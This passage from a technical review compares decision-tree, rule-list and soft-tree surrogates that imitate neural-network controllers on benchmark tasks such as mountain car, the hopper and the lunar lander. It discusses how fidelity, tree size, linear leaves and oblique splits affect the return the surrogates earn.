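| Swimmer | 20,000 | 10 | 130–160 | 95% | 1.3 |
| Pendulum | 5,000 | 10 | 125–160 | 93% | 2.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5,000 | 8 | 70–80 | 85% | 3.5 |
| Reacher (a robot arm) | 20,000 | 16 | 120–190 | 56% | 1.2 |
| Half-cheetah | 40,000 | 20 | 160–240 | 47% | 1.1 |
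| Lunar lander | 5,000 | 14 | 185–255 | 39% | 1.9 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 20,000 | 18 | 145–225 | 17% | 1.3 |
| Double pendulum | 20,000 | 16 | 165–245 | 5% | 1.4 |

The size score overstates the size of trees with constant leaves. It counts all 17 state variables for each half-cheetah leaf, although the leaf holds only six numbers, one per joint. The best half-cheetah trees have size scores of about 6,000, but a list of their split variables, thresholds and leaf actions would have fewer than 2,000 entries. Leaf counts are a safer basis for comparing these trees with others.

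The paper defines the return ratio inconsistently. In the main text it is the surrogate's return divided by the teacher's, but in the appendix captions it is the reverse. On the pendulum, returns are never positive, and the tree with a single split has a ratio of 48%. Under the main text's definition, that tree would have lost less than half as much reward as the network, which is hardly believable. The captions' definition must apply there, so a ratio of 93% means that a tree lost about 8% more reward than its teacher. On mountain car, only the main text's definition makes sense.

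How far do these scores reflect the limits of constant leaves? Three features of the set-up probably lowered them.

The first is the amount of data. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues observe that the trees overfit, since training error kept falling while test error levelled off. On the lunar lander, the training error at depth 14 was 0.054 and the test error 0.102. The gap between the two errors is widest in the four tasks with at most 5,000 sampled states and small in the five with at least 20,000, which suggests that the leaves held too few states. Noisy labels can't explain the gap, because the teacher networks are deterministic. More labels from the network would narrow it.

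The trees also stopped growing early. Raising the depth limit for half-cheetah from 13 to 20 left the return ratio at 47% and the training error almost unchanged. An unrestricted tree can separate all its training states and reach zero training error, so some other rule, probably a minimum number of states per leaf, must have stopped the growth. Larger trees have done better on this task. Ringer and Tokic's 1,024-leaf tree achieved 56% of its teacher's return, and Bastani and colleagues' tree, with almost 4,900 leaves, achieved 96%. The comparison is loose because Ringer and Tokic's teacher had about twice the return of Bastani and colleagues' teacher and may have been harder to copy.

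Finally, the DAgger loop added a state only when the tree's action was off by more than 1, which is a large error for a single action between −1 and 1. Smaller errors never led to new data, although Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suspect that small deviations topple the double pendulum. This can't fully explain the 5%, because surrogates with linear formulas performed far better under the same sampling rules.

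The low scores are therefore good evidence about trees with up to about 250 leaves trained on modest amounts of data, but weaker evidence about larger trees. This hardly changes the conclusion for a human reader, since 250 leaves are already a lot to read.

The depth sweeps also allow the forecast described earlier. On mountain car, which has two state variables, the training error roughly halved each time the number of leaves doubled. On the swimmer, which has eight, it fell from 0.120 with 2 leaves to 0.062 with about 30, so halving it took almost four doublings. Both rates are close to those given by the formula for linear teachers, though the closeness is partly luck because these teachers are not linear. At the same rate, halving the swimmer's error again would take about 500 leaves.

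### Why return jumps while error falls gradually

The mountain car trees improved steadily in fidelity, but their return leapt at the last step:

| Depth | Leaves | Training error | Test error | Return ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.105 | 0.109 | 15% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.068 | 0.071 | 27% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.035 | 0.046 | 45% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.019 | 0.033 | 57% |
| 5 | 26 | 0.007 | 0.020 | 99% |

Error is an average over states, and each new split reduces it a little, but return often depends on whether the controller passes a threshold. The mountain car either gathers enough speed to reach the top or rolls back, and most of the reward comes from reaching the top. The nine runs typically differed from their average by about 27 percentage points at a depth of 4 (15 leaves) but hardly differed at a depth of 5 (26 leaves). We would expect this if the car sometimes reached the top with the smaller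 trees and almost always did with the larger ones.

A single extra leaf can determine whether the tree keeps the state in range. The machine is again x′ = 1.2x + u, but with a gentler teacher, u = −0.25x. Each run starts at x = 0.9 and ends if x leaves the range from −1 to 1. At x = 0.9, the state grows by 0.18 per step without control, so the tree needs a push stronger than 0.18. With L equal leaves, its strongest push is 0.25 · (1 − 1/L).

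- With three leaves, the strongest push is 0.167. The state creeps outwards and leaves the range after six steps.
- With four leaves, the strongest push is 0.1875. The state moves inwards and never leaves the range.

Adding a fourth leaf raises the explained variance only from 89% to 94%, but the run can then continue indefinitely instead of ending after six steps. A fifth or sixth leaf would improve the fidelity further without changing the length of the run.

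The benchmark shows both parts of this pattern. Between depths of 2 and 4, the swimmer's test error fell by only a quarter, while its return ratio rose from 19% to 72%. On the double pendulum, the test error fell from 0.112 to 0.042, but the return ratio never exceeded 5%, presumably because even the best tree did not cross the threshold. In a third case, the inverted pendulum, the test error stayed at 0.007 from a depth of 7 to a depth of 10, but the return ratio rose from 72% to 92%. The later splits apparently corrected the actions in a few states that hardly affect the average error but determine whether the pole falls.

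Rare, decisive states can also make trees of the same size behave very differently. In a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees*, Cichocki (2025) used DAgger to fit trees with a leaf limit to neural networks. Two 15-leaf trees for the inverted pendulum looked much alike and had similarly low training errors, but one balanced the pole for all 10,000 steps while the other dropped it after an average of 597. A reviewer who compared them only on paper could easily approve the wrong one. The worse tree came a few rounds later in the same training loop. Cichocki's explanation is that a good tree keeps the pole from tilting far, so the rounds it controls add only safe states to the training data, and the next tree handles dangerous states poorly. Once a bad tree takes over, it reaches dangerous states again, and the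 trees trained after it improve.

### How small a working tree can be

Cichocki's best trees were much smaller than those in the benchmark. Trees with twelve leaves matched the network on both the inverted pendulum and the swimmer, while those with fewer than ten did poorly. In the benchmark, inverted pendulum trees with about 15 leaves kept only 46% of the return. Much of the difference probably comes from selection. Cichocki kept the best tree from many DAgger rounds, each with 5,000 new states, whereas Lopez-Miguel and colleagues averaged over nine runs. Limiting the number of leaves also allowed splits to go where they were most useful. So although some 12-leaf trees work, a typical one may not.

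Selection did not produce trees that matched the network on the hopper, which has 11 state variables and three actions. Trees with fewer than 50 leaves earned less than 1,000 points, against the network's 3,766, and even trees with 1,000 leaves earned only about 3,000. The hopper was also among the hardest tasks in the benchmark, and this result makes it less likely that the low score there was due only to the data.

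Tasks with discrete actions need fewer leaves. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* compares VIPER with DTPO, which trains a tree without a teacher, at limits from 2 to 128 leaves. All its tasks have discrete actions, including a pendulum task that allows only full torque to the left or right. The best trees came close to the highest return with 4 leaves on cart-pole and 16 on the pendulum. For cart-pole swing-up, a harder task in which the pole starts hanging down, the paper reports 64 leaves in its text but at least 128 in a figure caption. The two methods were about equally good at 128 leaves, but at smaller sizes VIPER did better on the pendulum and DTPO did better on swing-up. A poor result with few leaves may therefore be due to the fitting method.

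Those counts come from the best of six runs. Four leaves can be enough for ordinary cart-pole, but in a separate comparison with a limit of 16 leaves, VIPER averaged 367 of 500 points over three runs, with a standard error of 121. Its teacher networks averaged only 306, so some of the poor trees probably copied poor networks. Plotting every run, not just the best, would show these poor results.

One can also start with a large tree and remove branches while monitoring the return. Ringer and Tokic did this on ten tasks, four of them with discrete actions. Their most successful method runs the tree, counts how often it visits each node, and removes the least visited nodes. If the return drops too far, it restores them and tries removing smaller groups. This check is essential because a rarely visited node may be the one that prevents a crash. On most tasks, the return fell slowly as the tree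 shrank, then collapsed below a certain size.

The lunar lander with continuous thrust was less orderly:

| Leaves | Return, as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 90% |
| 654 | 83% |
| 126 | 62% |
| 116 | 52% |
| 33 | 74% |
| 32 | 78% |
| 31 | 64% |

The return peaked at 32 leaves, but this may be partly luck. Trees with one leaf more or fewer did clearly worse, and returns varied widely at every size. Pruning may also have removed harmful branches, since Ringer and Tokic saw the return rise with pruning on another task as well. Because the curve has so many ups and downs, each size needs several repeats before one can be called the best.

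Pruning by return also has a drawback for explanations, because it keeps what the tree needs to perform well but discards behaviour of the network that earns no reward, such as an odd habit in a harmless situation. If the tree is meant to explain the network, each removal should also have to pass a fidelity check.

### When a program checks the tree

A program that checks safety rules can process far more leaves than a person can, so the limit on leaves is computing time. The trees in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* imitate networks that steer small teams of drones on a grid, with five discrete actions. Agreement with the network rose from 91.2% at a depth of 10 to 97.9% at a depth of 15, where each tree had about 1,800 leaves. Increasing the depth to 20 added another 2,400 leaves but raised agreement by only 0.4 percentage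 points, and it made verification 71% slower. For human auditors, the paper suggests extracting subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions.

For the drones, better inputs improved the trees' agreement with the network more than extra leaves did. With raw observations, trees of depth 15 agreed with the network in only 78.2% of cases. Hand-designed inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, raised agreement by almost 20 percentage points. One well-chosen input may replace many splits, so it is worth checking for one before raising a leaf limit.

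Even 97.9% agreement is far too low to transfer a proof from the tree to the network. Suppose that a tree causes a collision with probability p and disagrees with the network in a share ε of states. Over a run of H steps, the paper bounds the network's collision probability by

p + H · ε.

Here p = 0.003, H = 200 and ε = 0.021, which gives 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative. To guarantee the paper's safety limit of 1%, the disagreement would have to be below 0.0035%, but the curve had almost flattened out at 98.3% agreement. The evidence for the network itself therefore comes from simulation. The networks collided in 0.2% of 10,000 simulated episodes, close to the 0.3% calculated for the trees.

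If the tree will be the controller, designers can use a stricter method to shrink it. *dtControl2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský et al., 2026) extends a tool that stores controllers as decision trees. The user sets an allowed performance loss ε, and the tool builds a smaller tree that is guaranteed to perform within ε of the optimum. The resulting trees are orders of magnitude smaller than those of earlier tools. The method requires a model of the machine as a Markov decision process, which specifies the probability of each possible outcome of an action. The guarantee covers only the tree's performance, so the tree may still be a poor copy of the network.

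## Trees and rules with a formula in each region

An alternative to adding leaves is to keep the tree's hard borders and put a linear formula in each leaf, so that the action varies with the state inside a region. Suppose a teacher's action is −2x, but its motor limits the action to between −1 and 1. For x between −1 and 1, the action is then 1 up to x = −0.5, −2x from there to x = 0.5, and −1 beyond that. A tree with three linear leaves copies this exactly, while a tree with constant leaves needs 20 to keep its largest error at 0.05.

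### Finding the borders

M5, an early algorithm for such trees, first grows an ordinary tree with constant leaves and then fits linear regressions while pruning it. It therefore chooses borders that suit constants, which can be the wrong borders for formulas. For the teacher with the limited motor, the best first cut for constants is at 0, and the next two are at about −0.32 and 0.32. The teacher's output bends at −0.5 and 0.5, so each outer leaf contains a bend that one straight line cannot fit.

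A slower search fits a straight line on both sides of every candidate cut and compares the errors. Its first cut is also at 0, but its next two are exactly at −0.5 and 0.5. The two middle leaves then have the same formula, −2x, so merging them gives the ideal three regions.

Liu, Schulte and colleagues used linear leaves to explain networks that choose among a few discrete actions in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (2018). Such a network predicts Q(s, a), the expected future reward of each action, and picks the action with the highest value. Liu and colleagues built one tree per action to predict these values. Their algorithm takes states from the network's play, sorts them into leaves and adjusts each leaf's formula step by step. It splits a leaf only when the formula stops improving, but like M5 it picks the split that would be best if each new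 leaf predicted a constant.

They compared these trees with CART and with two versions of M5, one with constant leaves and one with linear leaves. CART grew far more leaves than the new trees but did not fit the network better than any of the other methods. Both versions of M5 fitted better than the new trees on mountain car and the game Flappy Bird. The new trees fitted better on cart-pole, and their returns were closest to the networks' overall.

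Green and Sheppard later tested the same trees in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, training them on cart-pole networks that balanced the pole for the full 500 steps. The best trees balanced it for only about 75 steps. The trees with the most accurate predictions, off by a median of 1.13, balanced it for 15 steps, fewer than the 21 achieved with random pushes.

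The scale of the Q-values probably explains much of this. With one point per step and a discount of 0.99, Q-values can reach 100, but those of the two actions often differ by very little because the network can correct a wrong push one step later. An error of 1.13 is small relative to 100 but can still change which action has the higher value. Fitting the controller's actions directly, as all the surrogates below do, is therefore a better way to explain it.

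Green and Sheppard also found that pruning helped more than one might expect, given that the labels had no noise. For one of the two cart-pole networks, it cut the trees from 121 leaves to 64 and the median error from 3.30 to 1.20. Fitting a linear leaf requires estimating a coefficient for every variable, which takes more states than fitting a constant leaf, so leaves with few states easily get a poor formula.

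### Cubist and RuleFit

Cubist, a descendant of M5, produces a list of rules instead of a tree. Each rule has conditions on single variables, such as "angle above 0.1 and speed below 0.3", followed by a linear formula for the action. When rules overlap, Cubist averages their outputs. A machine with several actions needs a separate list for each.

RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008, uses rules differently. It takes conditions from a set of decision trees and turns each into a term that is either on or off. It then adds all of them to one linear formula for the whole state space:

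u(s) = b₀ + Σ bⱼ · sⱼ + Σ cₖ · rₖ(s),

where rₖ(s) is 1 if rule k applies and 0 otherwise. A rule can therefore raise or lower the action by a fixed amount, but the slopes bⱼ are the same everywhere. The teacher with the limited motor has a slope of −2 in the middle and 0 at the sides, so RuleFit has to settle on a compromise slope and patch the rest with steps. The model stays short, since each rule adds only one coefficient. To find the action in a given state, however, a reader has to look up every rule that applies and add up the effects.

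### ORCAID

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues designed ORCAID to combine linear formulas with oblique splits. It grows a tree on the clustered and resampled states as follows:

1. Pick a few states at random and compute the flat border that passes through them. In two dimensions this is the line through two points. Repeat this for many random picks.
2. For each border, fit a linear regression on each side and compute the average squared error, weighted by the number of states. Keep the border with the smallest error.
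3. If that error is still too large, refine the border with differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of candidates and combines the better ones.
4. Split the data at the border and repeat on each side. Stop when a formula fits well enough, when too few states are left, or at the depth limit.
5. In each leaf, drop every variable whose coefficient is tiny or whose removal hardly increases the error.
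6. Merge neighbouring leaves if one formula fits both nearly as well as two, and simplify the conditions of the merged regions.

The whole procedure runs inside a DAgger loop. On half-cheetah, it takes about 30 minutes, compared with 22 minutes for Cubist and 15 seconds for CART.

On mountain car, the merging step left only two rules, and the paper reports that they perform as well as the network:

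```
if c0 or c2 or c3:   push = 0.8x + 0.4
otherwise:           push = 0.6x - 0.5v - 0.9
```

Here x is the car's position and v its velocity, both scaled from 0 to 1, so a v of about 0.5 means the car is standing still. The conditions c0, c2 and c3 are linear tests on x and v, with five coefficients in total.

The first formula gives values between 0.4 and 1.2, so the motor always pushes the car right, and harder the further right the car is. The second gives values between −1.4 and −0.3, so the motor always pushes the car left. The motor limits values to between −1 and 1. The controller switches between right and left, as expected for a car that has to rock itself up a hill, and the formulas only adjust the strength of the push.

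The velocity term in the second rule is odd. Pushing in the direction of motion adds energy, yet the push to the left gets weaker the faster the car moves left. We can't tell from the rules whether the network behaves this way or whether the regression produced the term by accident. One could check by running the network at several velocities with the position held fixed.

### Scores on nine tasks

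Lopez-Miguel and colleagues compared ORCAID with Cubist, RuleFit and CART on the nine-task benchmark. The table gives each surrogate's return ratio, and its size in brackets. Size counts coefficients and conditions, so it is a better measure of how much there is to read than the number of regions, although it overstates this for CART's trees.

| Task | ORCAID | Cubist | RuleFit | CART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
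| Mountain car | 98% (24) | 97% (49) | 82% (61) | 99% (185) |
| Pendulum | 92% (59) | 95% (250) | 60% (43) | 93% (1,625) |
| Inverted pendulum | 84% (19) | 82% (27) | 78% (61) | 85% (848) |
| Swimmer | 90% (62) | 101% (2,761) | 87% (109) | 95% (2,384) |
| Reacher | 80% (457) | 81% (4,820) | 42% (212) | 56% (3,328) |
| Half-cheetah | 78% (3,215) | 85% (7,500) | 46% (721) | 47% (6,032) |
| Lunar lander | 90% (316) | 88% (1,161) | 79% (137) | 39% (4,099) |
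| Hopper | 89% (720) | 86% (850) | 85% (287) | 17% (4,238) |
| Double pendulum | 103% (146) | 69% (1,595) | 7% (94) | 5% (4,147) |

CART keeps up on the first four tasks and falls far behind ORCAID and Cubist on the other five. Between ORCAID and Cubist, the returns differ clearly only on the double pendulum and the swimmer. Even the double pendulum result is uncertain, since Cubist's 69% has a standard error of 14 points. (For half-cheetah, another table in the paper gives ORCAID 84% at the same depth.)

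ORCAID's models are smaller on some tasks, but this advantage depends on which version of each surrogate one compares. On the reacher, ORCAID reached 80% with a size of 457, while Cubist needed about 3,900. On the swimmer, Cubist reached 95% with ten rules and a size of about 200, while ORCAID needed 460 for the same return. The table shows a much larger Cubist model for the swimmer because Lopez-Miguel and colleagues kept adding rules as long as the test error fell.

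That criterion can be misleading, as the inverted pendulum shows. With a single rule, which is one linear formula, Cubist matched the network's return (101%, with a standard error of 5 points). The four-rule version in the table had half the test error but reached only 82% of the network's return. One linear formula for the whole state space is worth trying before fitting any tree.

### Why slope matters more than error

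On the hopper, CART copied the network's actions almost as closely as ORCAID did but earned far less reward. Some of the smaller models make the contrast even sharper:

| Surrogate on the hopper | Test error | Return ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CART, depth limit 18 | 0.056 | 17% |
| ORCAID, depth limit 4 | 0.051 | 89% |
| Cubist, 10 rules | 0.058 | 85% |
| RuleFit, 28 rules | 0.077 | 85% |
| ORCAID, two regions | 0.080 | 72% |

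ORCAID with only two regions had a clearly larger error than CART but earned four times as much. On the lunar lander, RuleFit and CART had almost the same error (0.100 and 0.102), but RuleFit earned 79% and CART 39%.

The loop x′ = 1.2x + u suggests why. The teacher is u = −0.7x, and the four-leaf tree copies it with a mean squared error of 0.0102. The weaker surrogate u = −0.5x has a larger error, 0.0133. But it turns the loop into x′ = 0.7x, so the state shrinks by 30% per step and settles at 0, while the tree keeps chattering. Any formula with a slope between −2.2 and −0.2 settles the state, even if the slope is far from the teacher's. A constant leaf has a slope of zero, which is outside this range.

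A leaf with a constant output cannot make the corrections that keep an unstable machine in place. Near the desired motion these corrections are small, so leaving them out barely raises the mean squared error. The hopper and the double pendulum fall over without continual correction. The swimmer cannot fall, and CART's return on it was as good as ORCAID's at the same error.

Slopes alone do not guarantee a high return. RuleFit also has slopes, but its return on the double pendulum was only 7%, and its error there was as large as CART's. ORCAID's return on that task rose from 43% to 103% as its error fell from 0.019 to 0.012. The double pendulum probably needs slopes that differ between regions, which RuleFit cannot provide.

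### Oblique splits or linear formulas?

ORCAID differs from CART in both its splits and its leaves. To separate the two, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also ran ORCAID with a constant in each region, on the pendulum and the swimmer. Here are those results next to CART's at the same depth:

| Task and depth limit | CART | Oblique splits, constants | Oblique splits, formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 1 | 48% | 60% | 65% |
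| Pendulum, 2 | 54% | 65% | 88% |
| Pendulum, 4 | 69% | 85% | 92% |
| Swimmer, 1 | 13% | 78% | 81% |
| Swimmer, 2 | 19% | 83% | 90% |

On the swimmer, nearly all of the gain comes from the oblique splits. A tree with one oblique split and a fixed pair of joint torques on each side gets 78% of the network's return. The swimmer moves by bending back and forth, and a weighted sum of its angles and speeds can separate the two strokes, but a single variable can't. On the pendulum, oblique splits and formulas both help, and at a depth of 2 the formulas help more.

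These are also two of the tasks on which a large CART tree does well, so the ablation provides little evidence about the hopper, the lander or the double pendulum. For those, the best available comparison is Cubist, which has formulas but no oblique splits. It raises the return from 17% to 86% on the hopper and from 39% to 88% on the lander, and ORCAID adds almost nothing to that. On the double pendulum, formulas account for the rise from 5% to 69%, and oblique splits may account for the rest. The comparison is loose because Cubist searches for its rules differently and fits each action separately. Still, linear formulas probably account for most of the return on machines that fall over, while oblique splits mainly reduce the number of rules.

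The ablation's size figures are less reliable than its returns. For the pendulum with one split, the paper lists a size of 13 whether the regions contain formulas or constants. By the paper's own definition of size, the version with constants should have a size of at most 7: three coefficients in the split, two conditions and two constants.

Other parts of ORCAID mattered less consistently. Without the DAgger loop, the swimmer's return at a depth of 2 fell from 90% to 72%, but the pendulum's did not change. Leaving out the merging step lowered return by at most two percentage points on either task and made the models larger.

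### Trees trained without a teacher

Trees with linear leaves can also learn to control a machine directly. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) introduced Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) for this purpose. Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, cannot adjust a hard split, because a small change in the threshold usually leaves the tree's output unchanged. Earlier work trained soft trees and hardened them afterwards, which can ruin the controller. On the lunar lander, one soft tree with linear leaves dropped from 289 points to −127 when hardened.

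An ICCT uses hard splits on single variables when it acts, but computes its gradients as if the splits were soft. For example, if a split weighs two variables as 2x₁ + x₂ > 1, the tree keeps only the variable with the larger weight and tests 2x₁ > 1, or x₁ > 0.5. The smaller weight still receives gradients, so x₂ can replace x₁ later in training.

Paleja and colleagues also limited how many variables each leaf's formula could use, which gives a direct comparison of constants with formulas:

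| Leaf output | Lunar lander | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 192 (32 leaves) | 374 (16 leaves) |
| Formula with 1 variable | 190 (8 leaves) | 438 (16 leaves) |
| Formula with 2 variables | 258 (8 leaves) | 459 (16 leaves) |
| Formula with 3 variables | 276 (8 leaves) | 449 (16 leaves) |
| Formula with all variables | 301 (8 leaves) | 477 (16 leaves) |
| Large neural network | 299 | 478 |

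On the lander, a tree with one variable in each leaf's formula performed about as well as a tree with four times as many constant leaves. A CART tree with 32 leaves that imitated the network through DAgger scored 185, about the same as the directly trained tree with constant leaves. This suggests that the constant leaves limited both trees' scores and that imitation lowered the score very little.

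In three traffic simulations, where the car receives the position and speed of every other vehicle, constants did about as well as formulas. In the figure-eight road simulation, constants scored 1,004, formulas with all variables scored 994, and formulas with two variables scored 1,089. Short formulas are therefore worth trying even when readability is not a concern.

The lander tree with one variable per leaf is simple enough to read aloud. For example, if the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the craft is rotating in the positive direction, the main engine's command is 2.1 times the tilt plus 0.2, and the side engines' command is 9.8 times the tilt minus 0.5. An extra tilt of 0.1 radians changes the side engines' command by almost 1, which is about half its range.

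*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), a longer paper on the same trees, proves that they can approximate any continuous function if they have enough leaves. The proof does not give the number of leaves needed, so it does not help in choosing a tree's size. The paper also discusses safety checks, such as whether a car ever accelerates too hard when a person is within 5 metres. Linear leaves keep such checks simple because a linear formula is largest at a corner of a box of states. To find that corner, one sets each variable to its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and to its lower limit if it is negative.

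An ICCT's shape has to be fixed before training. *SPLIT-PO*, a bachelor's thesis by Hellouin de Menibus (2025), gives every split a switch and adds a small penalty for each switch that is on, so that training turns off splits that help too little to justify the penalty. On the lunar lander, with formulas that could use all eight variables, training left no split that affected the output, so the tree acted as a single leaf. It scored 285, against 287 for a neural network. The leaf lands the craft with one linear formula per engine, 18 numbers in total, and a squashing function that keeps the commands within range.

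The thesis's comparison of SPLIT-PO with ICCTs is weak because the author could not run the original ICCT code, and their own version scored 78 with two variables per leaf, where Paleja and colleagues had reported 258.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues trained Cubist models to imitate neural networks that control a lander. With a single rule, and so a single formula, the models achieved only 42% of the networks' return. They needed 50 rules to reach 88%.

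### The tree inside a ReLU network

Linear leaves with oblique splits are a natural choice for imitating a network, because many networks are themselves trees of this kind. In a *ReLU network*, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs max(0, sum), so it is either off or passes the sum on unchanged. The teacher with the limited motor is a ReLU network with two hidden units:

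u = 1 − 2 · max(0, x + 0.5) + 2 · max(0, x − 0.5).

If both units are off, u = 1. If only the first is on, u = −2x. If both are on, u = −1. The second cannot be on alone, so the network has three linear pieces, the same three leaves as before.

The same steps work for any ReLU network. Asking whether a unit in the first layer is on amounts to an oblique split, since the unit tests a weighted sum of the state variables. Once all the answers for the first layer are known, the inputs to the second layer are linear formulas in the state, so the second layer's tests are oblique splits too. After the last layer, only one linear formula remains. The resulting tree is exact, with 100% fidelity in every state. (If the network squashes its output to fit the motor's range, the tree gives the value before squashing.)

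This tree is far too large to read. The pendulum networks in the benchmark have three inputs and hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. In three dimensions, n flat borders can cut space into at most 1 + n + n(n−1)/2 + n(n−1)(n−2)/6 pieces, so the 400 units in the first layer allow up to 10.7 million, and the second layer can divide each of them further. Trained networks usually have far fewer pieces, but one path through the tree may still involve 700 tests, each on a weighted sum. ORCAID's pendulum models had at most eight regions before merging, so they are a very coarse summary of this exact tree.

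The exact tree is still useful one leaf at a time. Standard software can compute the network's gradient at any single state, which gives the slopes of the piece containing that state. One can check a surrogate's leaf by comparing its coefficients with the network's gradients at the states in that leaf. If they agree, the coefficients are informative about the network. If the gradients vary widely within the leaf, its formula is only an average, and a single coefficient is weak evidence about the network.

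### What the formulas cost

A constant tells the reader what the machine does, but a formula has to be worked out, and this is easy to get wrong. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe a swimmer policy with two regions and say that in one of them the torques are negative, "as one can see in their formulas". The first torque in that region is

0.3 · (body angle) − 0.8 · (first joint angle) + (second joint angle) − 0.6 · (forward speed) + 0.4.

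When every variable is 0.5, the middle of its scaled range, the state falls in this region and the torque is +0.35. The torque's sign depends on the state, so the formula alone does not determine it.

Coefficients are also unreliable when variables are strongly correlated. If position and velocity are nearly equal in the data, −0.7x, −0.7v and −10x + 9.3v all fit about equally well, but they describe very different controllers. Dropping variables, as ORCAID does, shortens the formula but doesn't show which variable the network uses.

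Formulas also extrapolate. A constant leaf outputs an average of the teacher's actions, so it never leaves their range, but a formula can. The paper prints a complete ORCAID policy for the pendulum, in which x and y are the cosine and sine of the angle from upright and w is the rotation speed, all scaled to run from 0 to 1:

```
A:  0.24y + 0.97w >= 0.60
B:  0.19x + 0.41y + 0.89w >= 0.87
C:  0.39y + 0.87w - 0.30x >= 0.33

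A and B:          torque = 6.07 - 4.94x - 4.66y
A but not B:      torque = 3.47 - 1.11x - 1.04y - 1.41w
C but not A:      torque = 2.54x - 1.05y - 1.55
neither A nor C:  torque = 2.74x + 3.20y - 2.80
```

When the pendulum hangs low on one side and swings fast, the first formula can give a torque of 4.7, although the motor's limit is 2. Clipping the output at the limit makes this harmless for the machine, but a reader may still conclude from the large coefficients that the torque depends strongly on the angle there, when the motor is running at full power. Extrapolation can also help. In the worked loop, the correction −0.7x grows as the state moves further from zero, whereas the four-leaf tree's output never exceeds 0.525 in magnitude.

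Using a linear formula in each region still leaves jumps at the borders. The linear pieces of a ReLU network always meet at their borders, but ORCAID and Cubist fit each formula separately, so neighbouring formulas may not match there. In the pendulum policy, the pole is upright when x = 1 and y = 0.5. At w = 0.534, a slow rotation, the state crosses from "A but not B" to "A and B", and the torque jumps from 1.09 to −1.20, more than half of the motor's range. The torque speeds the pole up just below this speed and slows it down just above, so the state keeps returning to the border and the torque keeps switching, which is known as chattering. The network itself may change its torque steeply near upright, in which case part of the jump reflects the network's own behaviour. But linear formulas alone do not rule out chattering, particularly when a policy has only a few regions.

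## Soft trees and fuzzy rules

Linear formulas, unlike constants, let a surrogate's action vary within a region, but the action can still jump where two regions meet. Soft trees and fuzzy rules remove these jumps by blending the outputs of neighbouring regions. In simple cases, a soft tree and a set of fuzzy rules compute the same function.

### Soft splits

In a soft split, the right branch gets a share of

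p(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(w·s + b)))

and the left branch gets the rest. Here w·s + b is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant, so the border can be oblique, and β sets how sharply the share changes. In a deeper tree, each leaf's weight in the average is the product of the shares along its path.

In a simple example, the teacher is u = −0.7x and the tree has one soft split at x = 0, with 0.7 in the left leaf and −0.7 in the right leaf. At x = 0.3, the teacher's action is −0.21.

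- With β = 2, the right leaf gets 64.6% of the weight and the action is −0.204.
- With β = 20, the right leaf gets 99.8% and the action is −0.697, almost the same as with a hard split.

Both trees are continuous, but only the first controls well. In the loop x′ = 1.2x + u, the state settles at 0 only if the controller's slope there is between −2.2 and −0.2. This tree's slope at 0 is −0.35β, so β must be between about 0.6 and 6.3. With β = 20, the state keeps switching from one side of 0 to the other, as it does under a hard tree. Softening the borders of a chattering tree, such as Al-Tamari and Kadour's pole-balancing tree, would therefore help only if the overlap were wide enough.

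Wide overlaps make the tree harder to read. A soft tree of depth 5 has 32 leaves, and every action is a mixture of all of them. Some designers train a soft tree and then use only its most probable leaf. That makes single actions easier to explain but brings back the hard borders and the jumps.

### Soft and hard trees on cart-pole

In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues fitted hard and soft trees to the same cart-pole network. The network had 38,531 weights, chose between pushing left and pushing right, and scored the maximum of 200 in all 100 test episodes. They recorded about 148,000 of its decisions and fitted trees of depths 2 to 9.

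The smallest hard tree with an average reward of 200 needed 6 numbers, and the smallest such soft tree needed 52. The hard tree's count includes the variable and threshold of each split but not the actions in its four leaves, which would bring it to 10.

On mountain car, by contrast, a soft tree of depth 5 with 190 numbers came within the margin of error of its network's reward, while hard trees needed a depth of 7 and 330 numbers to match it. In a racing game played from screen images, the soft trees never completed the task, but hard trees matched the network once they were deep enough.

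These results provide little evidence about smooth control, since all three tasks have discrete actions. Each leaf of the soft tree holds a probability for each action, but the cart still receives a full push in one direction or the other. Each soft split also combines all the variables, so the mountain car result may come from the oblique borders alone.

### What a soft tree loses when it is hardened

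To make a soft tree readable, one can *harden* it by keeping only the variable with the largest weight in each split and turning the split into a yes-or-no test. Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020), in *CDT*, measured how much hardening degrades the tree. Their trees learned from hand-written controllers, not networks. They also tested their own design, the cascading tree, in which a first tree computes two weighted sums of the state variables and a second tree tests those sums.

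| Tree and task | Agreement, soft | Agreement, hardened | Reward, soft | Reward, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree, cart-pole (depth 2) | 94% | 50% | 500 | 40 |
| Cascading tree, cart-pole | 95% | 84% | 500 | 498 |
| Soft tree, lunar lander (depth 5) | 88% | 52% | 191 | −94 |
| Cascading tree, lunar lander | 90% | 65% | 200 | 7 |

With two possible actions, 50% agreement is no better than chance. A cart-pole rule quoted by Ding and colleagues shows how agreement can fall this low. Under the rule, the controller pushes the cart right when 3θ + ω > 0, where θ is the pole's angle and ω its rotation speed. A hardened split can keep only one of these variables. If it keeps the angle, the controller also pushes right when the pole leans slightly right but is swinging quickly to the left, and each such push adds to the swing.

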